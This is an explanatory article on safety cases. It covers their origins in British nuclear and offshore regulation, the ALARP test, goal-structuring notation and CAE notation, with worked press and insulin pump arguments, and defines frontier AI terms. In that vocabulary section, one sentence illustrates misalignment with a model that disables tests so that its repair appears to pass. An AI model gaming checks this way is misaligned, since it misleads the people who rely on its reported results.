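# Safety cases as structured arguments: goal-structuring notation, the ALARP test, and the assurance of frontier AI

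## What a safety case is and where the practice came from

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The organisation that builds or runs the system writes the case, and under most safety case regimes a regulator decides whether to accept it. The practice developed in Britain's nuclear, chemical and offshore oil industries. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) also lists rail, automotive, air, medical and defence among the industries that now use it. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, made safety cases for AI a research topic only in 2024, and the developers Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both written safety cases into their safety policies (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026).

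### The definition, phrase by phrase

*Acceptably safe* is a weaker claim than *safe*. Wilkinson (2002), an Australian offshore safety official, concedes in *Safety Cases* that absolute safety is probably possible only if society gives up hazardous activities altogether. The claim therefore needs a standard of acceptability. In Britain the standard is usually that risks are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means that the cost of any further available measure would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

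The phrase *for a given use in a given setting* means that a safety case covers a machine only in particular circumstances, and engineers take this literally. Britain's Military Aviation Authority, in its regulation *Air System Safety Cases*, tells each organisation that operates a given type of aircraft to keep its own case if the contexts of use differ. A contractor that flies the same aircraft only to test it after maintenance also needs a separate case, even though the two cases will share much of their evidence.

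The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), the reference document for a widely used way of diagramming safety arguments, defines an argument as a connected series of claims intended to establish an overall claim. Hawkins points out that most safety arguments are inductive, meaning that the evidence makes the conclusion probable but doesn't prove it, and later evidence can overturn the conclusion.

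*Evidence* is anything that bears on the claims, such as test results, design analyses, inspection records and operating history. The Military Aviation Authority holds that an argument without evidence is unfounded and that evidence without an argument, however much there is, is "unexplained". It adds that in practice people often get the emphasis wrong by collecting evidence without stating how it connects to the argument.

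That complaint helps to distinguish a safety case from three similar documents. A test report records what happened in the tests, but does not explain why these were the right tests to run or why good results should carry over to actual use. A certificate of compliance records that a product meets a standard, which is reassuring only to the extent that the standard covers the hazards of this product in this use. Hopkins (2012) notes in *Explaining “Safety Case”* that meeting industry standards does not automatically satisfy the British legal duty either, because a safer method may have been practicable.

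A risk assessment is the document most similar to a safety case. It estimates how likely various harms are and how bad they would be, and every serious safety case contains at least one. But the Military Aviation Authority considers a simple risk assessment insufficient for a complex aircraft, because risks accumulate and interact. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), guidance for Britain's nuclear inspectors, likewise treats safety assessment as one significant component of the case.

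The meaning of "safety case" varies slightly. The nuclear regulator takes it to mean all the documents an operator uses to demonstrate safety. The military regulator takes it to mean the argument together with its evidence, and calls the document that summarises them at a given time the safety case *report*. This distinction matters in practice because the owner of a military case must review it at least once a year and issue a new report each time. Writers on AI mostly use the military sense.

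### Hazard, risk and duty holder

The example of a power press is enough to introduce the basic vocabulary. This factory machine stamps metal parts by driving one half of a tool onto the other.

- **Hazard:** a potential source of harm. Here it is the closing tools.
- **Hazardous event:** an occurrence in which the hazard can actually do its harm. The press comes down while somebody's hand is between the tools.
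- **Risk:** the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Suppose that an unguarded press crushes a hand once in every 20 years of use, on average.
- **Residual risk:** the risk that remains after the chosen safety measures are in place. Suppose the employer fits a guard that locks the press whenever the guard is open, and the rate falls to once in 2,000 years. The residual risk is then a 1 in 2,000 chance per year of the same injury. The guard has changed the probability and left the severity alone.
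- **Duty holder:** the person or body legally responsible for controlling the risk. For the press it is the employer, and the inspector who visits the factory does not take that responsibility over.

According to the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the legal duty holder for an offshore platform is its operator if the platform produces oil or gas, and its owner if the platform serves another purpose, such as drilling.

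### Prescriptive rules and goal-setting rules

British law has regulated power presses through both prescriptive and goal-setting rules, and Wilkinson quotes an example of each. A prescriptive rule lays down a specific measure. The Power Press Regulations 1965, for example, forbade anyone to use a press after its tools had been set until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device on it. A goal-setting rule states the required result and leaves the employer to work out how to achieve it. The Factories Act 1961, for example, provided that "Every dangerous part of machinery shall be securely fenced", without specifying which parts or how.

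Prescription can work well. Observers widely credited the press regulations with a sharp fall in accidents, although Wilkinson doubts that anyone did the research to isolate the cause and suspects that active inspectors also helped. Detailed rules suit a machine that exists in thousands of similar copies and injures people in familiar ways, but an oil platform or a reactor is closer to one of a kind. Its operator will always know it better than any regulator, so, Wilkinson argues, the operator should analyse what could go wrong and the regulator should challenge the analysis.

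A safety case regime builds on this by requiring the operator to make an argument for safety before operating. Hopkins contrasts it with the American system as it stood in 2012, in which companies in many hazardous industries had to analyse their hazards but no regulator judged the plans before work began. He also describes a problem with enforcement that depends on specific rules. In late 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration proposed to fine the oil company BP $87 million over its refinery at Texas City, the site of an earlier disaster. Part of the dispute was about pressure relief valves that did not meet an industry performance standard. BP replied that the standard was only a recommended practice, and that existing valves at most American refineries did not meet it either. Hopkins writes that under a general duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable, the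 question would have been whether BP had done so, rather than whether a rule applied.

Wilkinson argues that operators who write their own safety cases are not regulating themselves, because once the regulator has accepted an operator's account of how it will run the plant, running it any other way is an offence. The regulator can also press for better standards than the operator proposed, and some prescriptive rules still apply, such as those on which incidents a company must report. This argument assumes a competent regulator, and Hopkins thinks that a regime without competent scrutiny will almost certainly fail. He cites the Royal Air Force's Nimrod, an aircraft that crashed in 2006 with a safety case that no outside regulator had examined. He adds that regulators would have to pay far more than they traditionally do for staff who can provide such scrutiny.

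### From Windscale to Piper Alpha

In 1957 a plutonium production reactor at Windscale, in the north-west of England, caught fire. The fire led to Britain's first Nuclear Installations Act and a nuclear inspectorate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*. The *Nuclear Installations Act 1965* consolidated the early legislation and allowed reactors only on licensed sites, with an exception for the state's own atomic energy authority. The site licence imposes the duty to write a safety case. According to the Office for Nuclear Regulation, licence condition 23 requires an adequate case for any operation that may affect safety, and conditions 14 and 15 cover producing cases and reviewing them periodically.

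For this reason, writers usually date the safety case to 1965, as Feakins and colleagues do. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, instead trace the practice to the nuclear industry of the 1950s. They place its conceptual basis in the 1990s, when researchers at the University of York and the consultancy Adelard made explicit, structured argument the core of a safety case. So the regulatory requirement is probably much older than the kind of argument people now associate with the term.

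Outside the nuclear industry, the groundwork for safety cases came from a planned review of workplace law rather than an accident. Lord Robens's inquiry reported in 1972 and led to the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. Wilkinson draws two principles from the approach that followed: those who create risks must control them, and the controls should be proportionate to the risk, taking cost into account. In 1974, several tonnes of cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, escaped from a chemical plant at Flixborough after a badly executed modification. The explosion killed 28 people and injured 36 on the site, with another 53 casualties recorded off-site.

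The Health and Safety Executive responded with an expert committee, which in 1976 proposed that operators of major hazards should identify them to the authorities, prevent and control accidents, and prepare to limit the damage. Britain planned its own regulations, but a chemical disaster at Seveso in Italy the same year led to a European directive, which Britain put into effect in 1984. Manufacturers then had to write a safety report describing their dangerous substances, their management system, the major accidents that could happen and the measures against them.

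The offshore oil industry was still outside these developments on 6 July 1988, when explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea and killed 167 men. Lord Cullen led the public inquiry, and John Wakeham, the energy secretary, presented its findings to Parliament in November 1990 (Hansard 1990). The first explosion occurred in the gas compression module, but Cullen found that the underlying causes were poor communication and weak management control. Inspectors had visited regularly and found deficiencies, and the government had successfully prosecuted the operator, Occidental, for some of them. But inspections did not focus enough on how Occidental managed safety. Cullen concluded that the company's senior managers "were too easily satisfied that safety was being maintained".

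Cullen's main recommendation, of 106, was that each operator should carry out a formal safety assessment of each installation and submit it to the regulator as a safety case. The case had to cover the company's safety management system, the control of major hazards, and the means of refuge, evacuation and rescue. New installations were not to start work until the regulator had accepted their safety cases. Most offshore rules were to set goals, though Cullen expected that some detailed rules would still be needed.

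The resulting regulations date from 1992 and took effect on 31 May 1993. They required an operator to demonstrate adequate safety management and show that it had reduced, or would reduce, the risks to personnel from major accidents to the lowest reasonably practicable level, according to the Health and Safety Executive's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995). After 30 November 1995 it was unlawful to run an installation without an accepted case. The Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* reports that by that date the regulator had accepted 225 cases for existing installations and refused none, though many operators won acceptance only by committing to major programmes of improvement. Others made changes while still writing their cases. Wilkinson describes a 1970s platform whose operator, while preparing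 the case, found excessive lengths of pressure relief pipework without emergency shutdown valves and spent some £6 million fixing this.

### The vocabulary of AI

AI researchers narrowed the safety case when they borrowed it. In the older industries, a safety case is through-life, meaning that it covers a system from design through operation to withdrawal. Feakins and colleagues quote two founding AI definitions from 2024, one by Clymer and colleagues and one by Buhl and colleagues, and both tie the case to *deployment*, the point at which a system goes into use.

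A **frontier model** is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time, so last year's frontier model may no longer be one. Development begins with **pretraining**, in which the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a very large collection of documents and acquires broad knowledge and skills. Further training shapes how it behaves. One important method is **reinforcement learning**, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring process rates them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that highly rated behaviour becomes more likely. The score may come from human judges, another model or an automatic check, such as whether a program runs correctly. Developers choose the score but do not write the resulting behaviour line by line, as a programmer would, which is one reason an argument from design is harder to make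 for a model than for a power press.

**Internal deployment** is the developer's own use of a model, for instance to write the company's software or run its experiments. **External deployment** makes the model available to others, through an app or a connection to customers' software, or by publishing the model itself for download. A safety case for one does not carry over to the other. A model inside the company may have access to valuable code and computing power that no customer could give it, while a public release exposes the model to users the developer cannot vet.

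A **capability evaluation** tests what a model can do, using tasks such as computer break-in exercises or questions about making dangerous pathogens. It does not measure whether the model would use that ability unprompted. **Misalignment** is a model's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend. For example, a model asked to repair a program might disable the tests so that its work appears to pass. This can happen even when every user is honest. A model can also be dangerous through misuse, without being misaligned, if it writes malicious software because a criminal asked for it.

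## The parts of goal-structuring notation and the rules for joining them

Goal-structuring notation (GSN) is a diagram language that shows how claims rest on other claims and ultimately on evidence. Hawkins calls it the most commonly used notation for safety arguments. It grew out of a model of everyday reasoning that the philosopher Stephen Toulmin published in *The Uses of Argument* (1958).

### Toulmin's model and the work at York

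Toulmin's model treats an argument as a series of answers to a sceptic. Suppose an engineer *claims* that a power press's drive belts cannot injure the operator's hands. If the sceptic asks what evidence she has, she gives her *data*, the fact that a steel cage surrounds the belts. If he asks how that supports the claim, she gives a *warrant*, a general rule connecting the data to the claim. Here the rule is that people cannot touch moving parts inside a closed cage. If he doubts the rule, she offers *backing*, such as accident records from other caged machines. She should also admit any *rebuttal*, a circumstance in which the rule would not apply, such as somebody opening the cage while the belts are moving.

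In the early 1990s, researchers at the University of York tried to apply this model directly to industrial safety cases. According to York's *The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)*, the engineers who tried it needed to present their reasoning at several levels of abstraction. Toulmin's layout covers a single step from data to claim, but a safety case may have hundreds of steps, and the data for one step is often a claim that needs its own support. The researchers therefore borrowed a hierarchy from requirements engineering, where some methods break a system's objectives into smaller ones. That is probably why claims in GSN are called "goals".

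Most safety cases at the time relied on prose. Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, reproduces a passage from a real one. The passage cites numbered sections of other documents, then states that test operation will need limits while engineers gather data "to determine the extent of the problem". A reader can't easily tell from this whether the hazard is under control. Kelly accepts that well-organised text can state an argument clearly, but he worries mainly that the people who build, check and approve a system may each understand the same text differently. In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, he and his York colleague John McDermid add that authors often leave their assumptions unstated and take the context for granted.

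Kelly's 1998 doctoral thesis supplied the settled definition of GSN that the first York papers lacked. An industry group issued the first community standard in 2011. Adelard, which sells software for drawing GSN diagrams, later reported that 75% of British military aircraft had a GSN-based safety case.

### Six elements and two links

| Element | Symbol | What it holds | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
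| Goal | Rectangle | A claim | One sentence that is either true or false |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | A description of how a goal follows from the goals beneath it | "Argument by…" or "Argument over…" |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to an item of evidence | A noun phrase |
| Context | Rectangle with rounded ends | Information that fixes the meaning or scope of a goal or strategy | A noun phrase for a document, a sentence for a definition |
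| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported | A sentence |
| Justification | Oval marked J | A reason for stating a goal or choosing a strategy | A sentence |

The *supported by* link has a solid arrowhead. It may run from a goal to another goal, a strategy or a solution, and from a strategy to a goal. The *in context of* link has a hollow arrowhead and may run from a goal or strategy to a context, an assumption or a justification. The core notation permits no other connections, so a strategy cannot link directly to a solution, and no link can start from a solution. The arrows point from a claim down to its support, opposite to the direction of inference. They cannot form a loop, because a goal would then support itself. One goal or solution may support several goals.

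When several arrows leave the same goal, the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group takes them to mean that the lower goals together are sufficient to establish the upper one. Most safety arguments are inductive, so this sufficiency is the author's assertion, which the reader may reject. Contexts and assumptions apply to the whole argument beneath them, but a justification applies only to the element it is attached to. A hollow diamond under a goal or strategy means that the author has not yet developed that part.

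A goal has to be a proposition, a statement that can be true or false, because the truth of the lower statements is supposed to establish the truth of the upper one. "Interlock testing" names an activity and "Test the interlock" gives an instruction, so neither can support anything. "Opening the cage cuts power to the drive" can serve as a goal because it is either true or false, and an engineer would know how to check it. ASEMS Online's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*, guidance for the UK Ministry of Defence, gives the example "Component A has no critical failure modes". Each goal should also contain only one claim, because otherwise evidence for half of a sentence may appear to support all of it.

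A solution only points to the evidence, and the goal above it states what the evidence shows. In a small example from Yuan and Kelly, a solution labelled "Testing" sits directly below the goal that extensive testing has shown no occurrence of hazard H1. That goal and a formal analysis support the top claim, that H1 cannot occur. A reviewer might distrust the tests, or might trust them and still deny that a hazard is impossible just because it never appeared in testing. If the solution read "tests prove that H1 cannot occur", the reviewer would have to separate these two doubts before raising either.

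A strategy adds no premise. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group advises that an author should be able to delete every strategy without changing the logic. It compares a strategy to the note "divide both sides by y" between two lines of algebra. That step is valid only if y is not zero. A GSN author would record a condition like this as an assumption attached to the strategy.

### The same argument in prose and in GSN

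The standard's running example is a press at a fictional plant in Whatford. The version below is shortened, and completes a branch about the drive machinery that the standard leaves unfinished. In prose, the argument might read:

> The press is acceptably safe to operate at the Whatford plant, because we have dealt with all the hazards on the hazard list. For instance, the drive machinery is unlikely to trap the operator's hands. A safety cage encloses the motor, clutch and drive belts, and opening the cage cuts power to the drive. The inspection report and the interlock tests confirm this.

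In GSN, it becomes:

```
Goal G1: The press is acceptably safe to operate at the
         Whatford plant.
  in context of
    Context C1: Press design description
  supported by
    Strategy S1: Argument over all identified operating hazards
      in context of
        Context C2: Hazard list
        Assumption A1: The hazard list includes every
                       credible hazard.
        Justification J1: The company's safety standard accepts
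                          hazard-by-hazard arguments.
      supported by
        Goal G2: The risk of the plunger trapping the operator's
                 hands is sufficiently low.      [undeveloped]
        Goal G3: The risk of the drive machinery trapping the
                 operator's hands is sufficiently low.
          supported by
            Goal G5: A safety cage encloses the motor, clutch
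                     and drive belts.
              supported by
                Solution Sn1: Inspection report, section on guards
            Goal G6: Opening the cage cuts power to the drive.
              supported by
                Solution Sn2: Interlock test record
        Goal G4: The risk of the drive machinery trapping the
                 operator's upper body is sufficiently low.
```

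[undeveloped]
```

The claim in the prose version covers every hazard on the list, but the discussion covers only one. The GSN version shows the other two as undeveloped goals. It also includes assumption A1, which the prose omits and on which the whole argument depends.

The structure also makes it easier to question whether G5 and G6 are enough to establish G3. Suppose the belts keep moving for four seconds after the power goes off. An operator could then open the cage and lose a finger, even though G5 and G6 are both true.

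### What Version 3 added

The current standard, Version 3, appeared in May 2021. Patterns and modules were already in use. York had published on patterns in 1997, and in 2000 QinetiQ and BAE Systems asked it to extend GSN to modular safety cases. According to the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021), Version 3 clarified both extensions and added notation for confidence arguments and for challenges.

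A **pattern** is a reusable argument with blanks, such as "{System} is acceptably safe to operate". A solid ball on a link means the author should repeat the branch, perhaps once for each hazard. A hollow ball marks an optional branch, and a solid diamond labelled "1 of 3" means the author should choose one of three branches. Engineers can use patterns for standard arguments, including the argument that a risk is ALARP. *Safety Case Patterns*, by the York researchers, warns that someone may reuse an argument where it does not fit. Version 3 therefore requires a written description with each pattern, which should cover when the pattern applies and what work remains after using it. The author must fill every blank before issuing the case, except in a *template*, which prints a repetitive argument once beside a table of the values to insert.

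**Modules** divide a large argument into parts, often because different companies write them. If a supplier makes the interlock for the press, it can publish the claim "The interlock cuts power when the cage opens" in its module and keep the supporting argument private. The press maker then cites that claim through an *away goal*, which repeats the supplier's wording exactly. This also asserts that the contexts of the two modules are compatible. If the supplier tested the interlock only between 5 and 40 °C and the plant is colder in winter, the contexts are incompatible even though the goals match. A *contract* between modules records how their goals match and can include an argument that their contexts are compatible.

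An **assurance claim point** is a small solid square on a link, or on an element that refers to a document. It points to a separate argument about how far to trust that item. The idea follows Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* separates the argument that a system is safe from the argument for having confidence in that safety argument. In the standard's example, the safety argument for a hypothetical insulin pump refers to the pump's design documents. One claim point leads to an argument about whether the documents are trustworthy, since the author might have used the wrong version. Another leads to an argument about whether they are appropriate, since a patient might have altered the pump.

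The **dialectic** elements let reviewers record objections in the diagram. A dashed arrow runs from a counter-claim or counter-evidence to the element or link it challenges, and a cross marks whatever the challenge defeats. Reviewers can also challenge a challenge. Core GSN had no equivalent of Toulmin's rebuttal, although some users drew a "problem" symbol, which the standard now discourages.

The four seconds of belt movement reveal a fault in the step from G5 and G6 to G3. The reviewer should not challenge Sn1 or Sn2, because the inspection report and test record may be sound. In GSN, the two links count as one inference, so she cannot challenge either separately. She must first insert a strategy between G3 and its supporting goals, such as "Argument by keeping hands away from moving parts", and then challenge the strategy.

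Experts must still judge how far a defeat spreads up the diagram. The standard is also inconsistent in its terms for *defeaters*, which are reasons to doubt some part of an argument. In one part, *rebuttal* means evidence for the opposite conclusion and *undercutting* means an attack on the reasoning. In another, rebuttal means a supported counter-argument and undercutting means the use of additional facts. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group acknowledges the inconsistency and promises to resolve it in the next version. Anyone who uses these terms should therefore say which sense they intend.

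### The same argument in CAE

Claims, arguments, evidence (CAE) is the other widely used notation, and several templates for AI safety cases use it. It came from Adelard, which also drew on Toulmin. Its claims correspond to GSN's goals, and its evidence corresponds to the items that GSN's solutions refer to. The main difference is the *argument* element, which combines Toulmin's warrant and backing. Here is the branch about the drive machinery:

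```
Claim 1: The risk of the drive machinery trapping the operator's
         hands is sufficiently low.
  Argument 1: The machinery cannot trap a hand that cannot reach
              it while it moves. The cage blocks access, and the
              interlock stops movement before a hand can get in.
    Claim 2: A safety cage encloses the motor, clutch and
             drive belts.
      Argument 2: The inspector examined the installed press.
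        Evidence 1: Inspection report
    Claim 3: Opening the cage cuts power to the drive.
      Argument 3: The tests used the installed interlock.
        Evidence 2: Interlock test record
```

To write Argument 1, the author has to explain why the two lower claims are enough. That explanation relies on the interlock stopping movement *before a hand can get in*, which is the weak point because nothing in the evidence shows that it does. In the GSN version, the author could leave out the strategy, although a careful author would have made the stopping time a separate goal. CAE at least provides a place for the reason, even if a careless author might have written only "by engineering judgement" there.

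GSN displays the conditions of an argument better than basic CAE, which has no separate symbols for context, assumptions and justifications. In basic CAE, the author must put these in the claims or the explanatory text, where a reader can overlook them. ASEMS Online treats claim trees, a similar notation built from claims, arguments and evidence, as a simplified form of GSN, and says a safety case that uses neither is not necessarily inferior. An author can usually translate an argument between GSN and CAE, so the choice of notation probably matters less than writing down the reason for each step.

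### Common drafting errors

The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group bases its list of errors on experience with real goal structures. One of these errors, the *leap of faith*, is too large a gap between two claims, or between a claim and its evidence. An author might support "The press is acceptably safe" directly with "A safety cage encloses the drive belts". The cage is relevant, but the reader has to guess which hazard it controls and what protects against the others. The remedy is to insert the missing goals.

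*Misused context* can be harder to notice. Suppose an author claims that a system fails less than once in a million years and attaches a fault tree as context. A fault tree shows which combinations of faults could cause a failure, so it is evidence for the claim and belongs in a solution. As context, it looks like background information, and a reviewer who checks only the chain of support may never examine it. Another author might enter "The system has no common-mode failures" as context, meaning that no single type of fault can disable several parts at once. That is a substantial assertion about the system, and an author who can't support it should at least mark it with the A of an assumption.

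Strategies cause a similar problem when they contain claims. "Interlocks used" is a claim about the press, and a claim inside a strategy gets no support of its own. The author should write "Argument by appeal to the use of interlocks" and state in a separate goal that the press has interlocks. Some authors *jump ahead* by starting from "Interlocks fitted to machinery" when the fundamental claim is that the risk is lower. Others write an "essay in the box", a long summary that puts several claims in one element.

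The standard also lists words that mean little without a definition, including "appropriate", "effective" and "normal". A term can also change its meaning between higher and lower goals. If "software" in the top goal means all the software, but in a lower goal means only the application software, the argument no longer covers the operating system, even though the word is the same.

### What a well-formed diagram leaves open

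An author can avoid breaking any rule of the notation and still produce a bad argument. For example:

```
Goal G1: The press is acceptably safe to operate.
  supported by
    Goal G2: The sky above the plant is blue.
      supported by
        Solution Sn1: Weather record
```

Software that checked the syntax would accept this diagram, because both goals are propositions, the solution is a noun phrase, the links are legal and there is no loop. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group uses a similar example to explain relevance, and states that using GSN does not establish the truth of an argument. *Tool Support for Assurance Case Development* (2022) calls such diagrams a "visual index" into the reasoning and evidence, which can be poor even when the diagram is tidy.

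Real failures are less obvious. Two branches may appear to support a goal independently although both rely on the same flawed model of the system. Test results may come from an earlier version of the software. The hazard list for the Whatford press may omit a tool shattering and throwing fragments across the room. A1 would then be false, and the diagram would not show it. ASEMS Online warns that reviewers find it harder to spot what is missing from an argument than to assess what is there, and that poor use of the technique can give "an unrealistic impression of rigour".

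Kelly reports that companies using GSN found arguments easier to understand and agreed on them sooner. This is modest evidence about communication, because he helped develop the notation and is describing users' experience rather than a controlled comparison. Clearer arguments should help reviewers find mistakes, but only if the reviewers know enough about presses to ask how long the belts keep moving.

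## Breaking a top-level safety claim into hazards, risks and evidence

An author who knows the symbols of GSN still has to decide which claims to put beneath the top one. Kelly's thesis set out a six-step method for this, which the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group includes in its standard. The author:

1. states the goal;
2. records the context a reader needs to understand it;
3. chooses a strategy for supporting it;
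4. records the context and assumptions behind the strategy, and justifies it if a reader might object;
5. applies the strategy to produce more specific goals, and returns to step 1 for each of them;
6. cites evidence instead, once a goal is specific enough for evidence to support it directly.

### An insulin pump, step by step

An insulin pump is a battery-powered device that pushes insulin through a thin tube into the tissue under the wearer's skin. Insulin lowers blood sugar, and a dose that is much too high or too low can kill. The pump described here and all its figures are fictional.

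The top goal is "The pump is acceptably safe for home use" (step 1). The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group allows an author to leave "safe" undefined at this level, because the argument underneath shows what it means. A number is more useful here, so the context sets a limit of one death per million pump-years, where a pump-year is one pump in use for one year. The context also identifies the pump version and defines home use (step 2).

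To choose a strategy, the author asks what reasons there are to believe the goal is true and what would convince the reader. One option is to restate the goal in more concrete terms. In an example from the standard, the claim that a system has "defence in depth" becomes the claim that three independent protection systems can shut it down. In the pump example, the author instead divides the goal into an argument over all identified hazards (step 3). The context for this strategy is the list of four hazards (step 4): too much insulin, too little insulin, infection where the tube enters the skin, and a shock or burn from the battery.

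Applying the strategy gives one goal for each hazard (step 5). The author shares the limit equally, so each hazard may cause at most 0.25 deaths per million pump-years. No test could measure a rate that low directly, so the author goes through the steps again and divides the first hazard, too much insulin, by cause:

| Cause | Frequency | Measure | Chance the measure fails | Chance the overdose kills | Deaths per million pump-years |
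|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The motor keeps running | Once in 1,000 pump-years | A separate circuit cuts the motor's power | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 0.10 |
| The software calculates the wrong dose | Once in 2,000 pump-years | A second processor caps the hourly dose | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 0.05 |
| The wearer enters ten times the intended dose | Once in 100 pump-years | The pump rejects doses above a personal maximum | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 0.10 |

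The last column is the product of the three figures before it, and it adds up to 0.25. Part of the goal structure now looks like this:

```
Goal G1: The pump is acceptably safe for home use.
  in context of
    Context C1: Pump design, version 2
    Context C2: Home use means use outside hospital by trained
                wearers aged two or over, or by their carers.
    Context C3: Acceptably safe means at most 1 death per million
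                pump-years.
  supported by
    Strategy S1: Argument over all identified hazards
      in context of
        Context C4: Hazard list
      supported by
        Goal G2: The hazard list is complete.      [undeveloped]
        Goal G3: Too much insulin causes at most 0.25 deaths per
                 million pump-years.
          supported by
            Strategy S2: Argument over each identified cause
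              supported by
                Goal G7: A motor that keeps running causes at most
                         0.10 deaths per million pump-years.
                  supported by
                    Goal G10: The motor keeps running at most once
                              in 1,000 pump-years.
                      supported by
                        Solution Sn1: Motor failure records
                    Goal G11: The cut-off circuit fails at most
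                              once in 1,000 demands.
                      supported by
                        Solution Sn2: Cut-off test report
                    Goal G12: At most 1 in 10 of these overdoses
                              is fatal.
                      supported by
                        Solution Sn3: Clinical review
                Goal G8: Wrong dose calculations cause at most
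                         0.05 deaths per million pump-years.

[undeveloped]
                Goal G9: Wrongly entered doses cause at most 0.10.

[undeveloped]
        Goal G4: Too little insulin causes at most 0.25.

[undeveloped]
        Goal G5: Infection causes at most 0.25.    [undeveloped]
        Goal G6: Shocks and burns cause at most 0.25.

[undeveloped]
```

G11 is specific enough to support with evidence (step 6). Suppose the maker simulates the motor fault 3,000 times and the circuit cuts the power every time. If the circuit failed on average at least once in 1,000 demands, the chance of 3,000 successes in a row would be at most about 5%. The result therefore supports G11 fairly well, provided the simulated faults resemble those in people's homes.

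Authors often lack the evidence they planned for. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group tells them to look for more and, if there is none, to weaken the claim directly above the evidence and recheck every claim that depends on it. With only 300 successful trials, the same reasoning supports a failure rate of about 1 in 100. G7 would then have to allow 1.0 deaths per million pump-years, which is the limit for the whole pump. The author would have to run more trials, change the design or give up G1 as it stands.

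### The premises behind the hazard step

The step from the individual hazards to "the pump is acceptably safe" is valid only if four premises hold:

1. The hazard list is complete.
2. The analysis covers interactions between hazards, causes and measures.
3. Each risk assessment is correct.
4. The individual claims add up to the top claim.

Let *R* be the true rate of deaths from the pump, *L* the limit, *r*₁ to *r*₄ the true rates for the four hazards, and *b*₁ to *b*₄ the maximum rates stated in the goals. If every fatal accident comes from a listed hazard, including accidents in which several things go wrong, then *R* ≤ *r*₁ + *r*₂ + *r*₃ + *r*₄. If the assessments are correct, each *r* is no larger than its *b*. If the *b*s also sum to no more than *L*, then *R* ≤ *L*. The hazards don't have to be independent, because a death that involves two of them counts twice in the sum, which makes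 the estimate too high rather than too low.

**Completeness.** Suppose the list omits a fifth hazard. The tube can wind around the neck of a sleeping toddler, and across all wearers this causes one death per 100,000 pump-years, or 10 per million. Each of the four listed hazards causes the 0.25 deaths per million pump-years that its goal permits. The total is 4 × 0.25 + 10 = 11 deaths per million pump-years, eleven times the limit, but G3, G4, G5 and G6 are all still true. A reviewer who checked only those branches would find no mistake. The maker could not compensate by improving its existing measures, because the total would still be ten times the limit even if the four listed hazards disappeared.

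A careful author might give each listed hazard 0.2 and keep the remaining 0.2 for anything the list has missed. That reserve would cover a few rare hazards, but not one fifty times its size.

Completeness therefore needs its own argument. One diagram in the standard makes "All relevant hazards are identified" a separate goal, like G2 here. In *A Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue*, Hawkins and Kelly let a software argument assume this, provided that somebody demonstrates it at the system level, because engineers can identify a system's hazards only by looking at the whole system.

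Such a demonstration usually appeals to the methods that produced the list. Guidance from the CAA, Britain's civil aviation regulator, covers several. In a brainstorming session, people with different expertise suggest what could go wrong. Failure modes, effects and criticality analysis starts from the ways each part can fail and works out the consequences. A hazard and operability study considers deviations from the intended operation, such as too much flow or none. The toddler example shows why one method is not enough. Analysts using either of the last two methods could miss the danger, because no part of the pump has failed and the insulin is flowing normally. A parent at the brainstorming session might have thought of it. Even several methods together can't prove that a list is complete, though it is somewhat reassuring when separate teams using different methods stop finding new hazards.

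**Interactions.** Multiplying to get the 0.10 in the first row of the table assumes that the cut-off circuit is no more likely to fail when the motor is faulty than at other times. Suppose the motor controller and the cut-off circuit share a power supply, and 1 in every 100 motor faults is caused by a voltage surge that also destroys the circuit. The chance that the circuit fails during a motor fault is then about 11 in 1,000, and the row rises from 0.10 to 1.1 deaths per million pump-years, which alone exceeds the limit for the pump.

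A measure against one hazard can also cause another. The cut-off circuit will sometimes trip when nothing is wrong and leave the wearer with too little insulin. If the team analysing that hazard finished before the circuit was added, its list of causes is out of date. Two faults that are harmless alone may also be fatal together. A failed alarm does no harm on a night when the dose is right, but it can make a slight overdose fatal because the wearer doesn't wake up to treat it.

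Each risk assessment depends on a list of causes, which can be incomplete just as the list of hazards can. For example, a fall in air pressure during a flight might push extra insulin out of the pump, and the table has no row for it. Hawkins and Kelly require a separate argument that engineers have completely and correctly identified the ways software can contribute to each hazard. They also point out that every stage of design can introduce new errors. If the maker's programmers later add a wireless remote control, somebody has to check for new ways the pump could deliver a wrong dose.

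The claims can be added only if they concern the same version of the pump, the same wearers and the same unit of time. An average can also hide a group at much higher risk. If all the fatal infections occur among the 1% of wearers with weak immune systems, an average of 0.25 per million is a rate of 25 per million for them. This rate would pass as acceptable in a case that relied only on the average. A British case would also have to show that the risks are ALARP as well as below a limit.

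### Other ways to divide the claim

Hazards are one basis for dividing a safety claim, and authors also use components, stages of the system's life and safety requirements.

| Divided by | Typical claim about the pump | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Too much insulin causes at most 0.25 deaths per million pump-years. | Hazards nobody listed, and combinations of faults |
| Component | The motor is safe. | Faults between components that each work as specified |
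| Life-cycle stage | Repair does not make the pump less safe. | The total risk of a hazard that arises at several stages |
| Requirement | The alarm meets the required loudness. | Requirements that are wrong or that nobody wrote |

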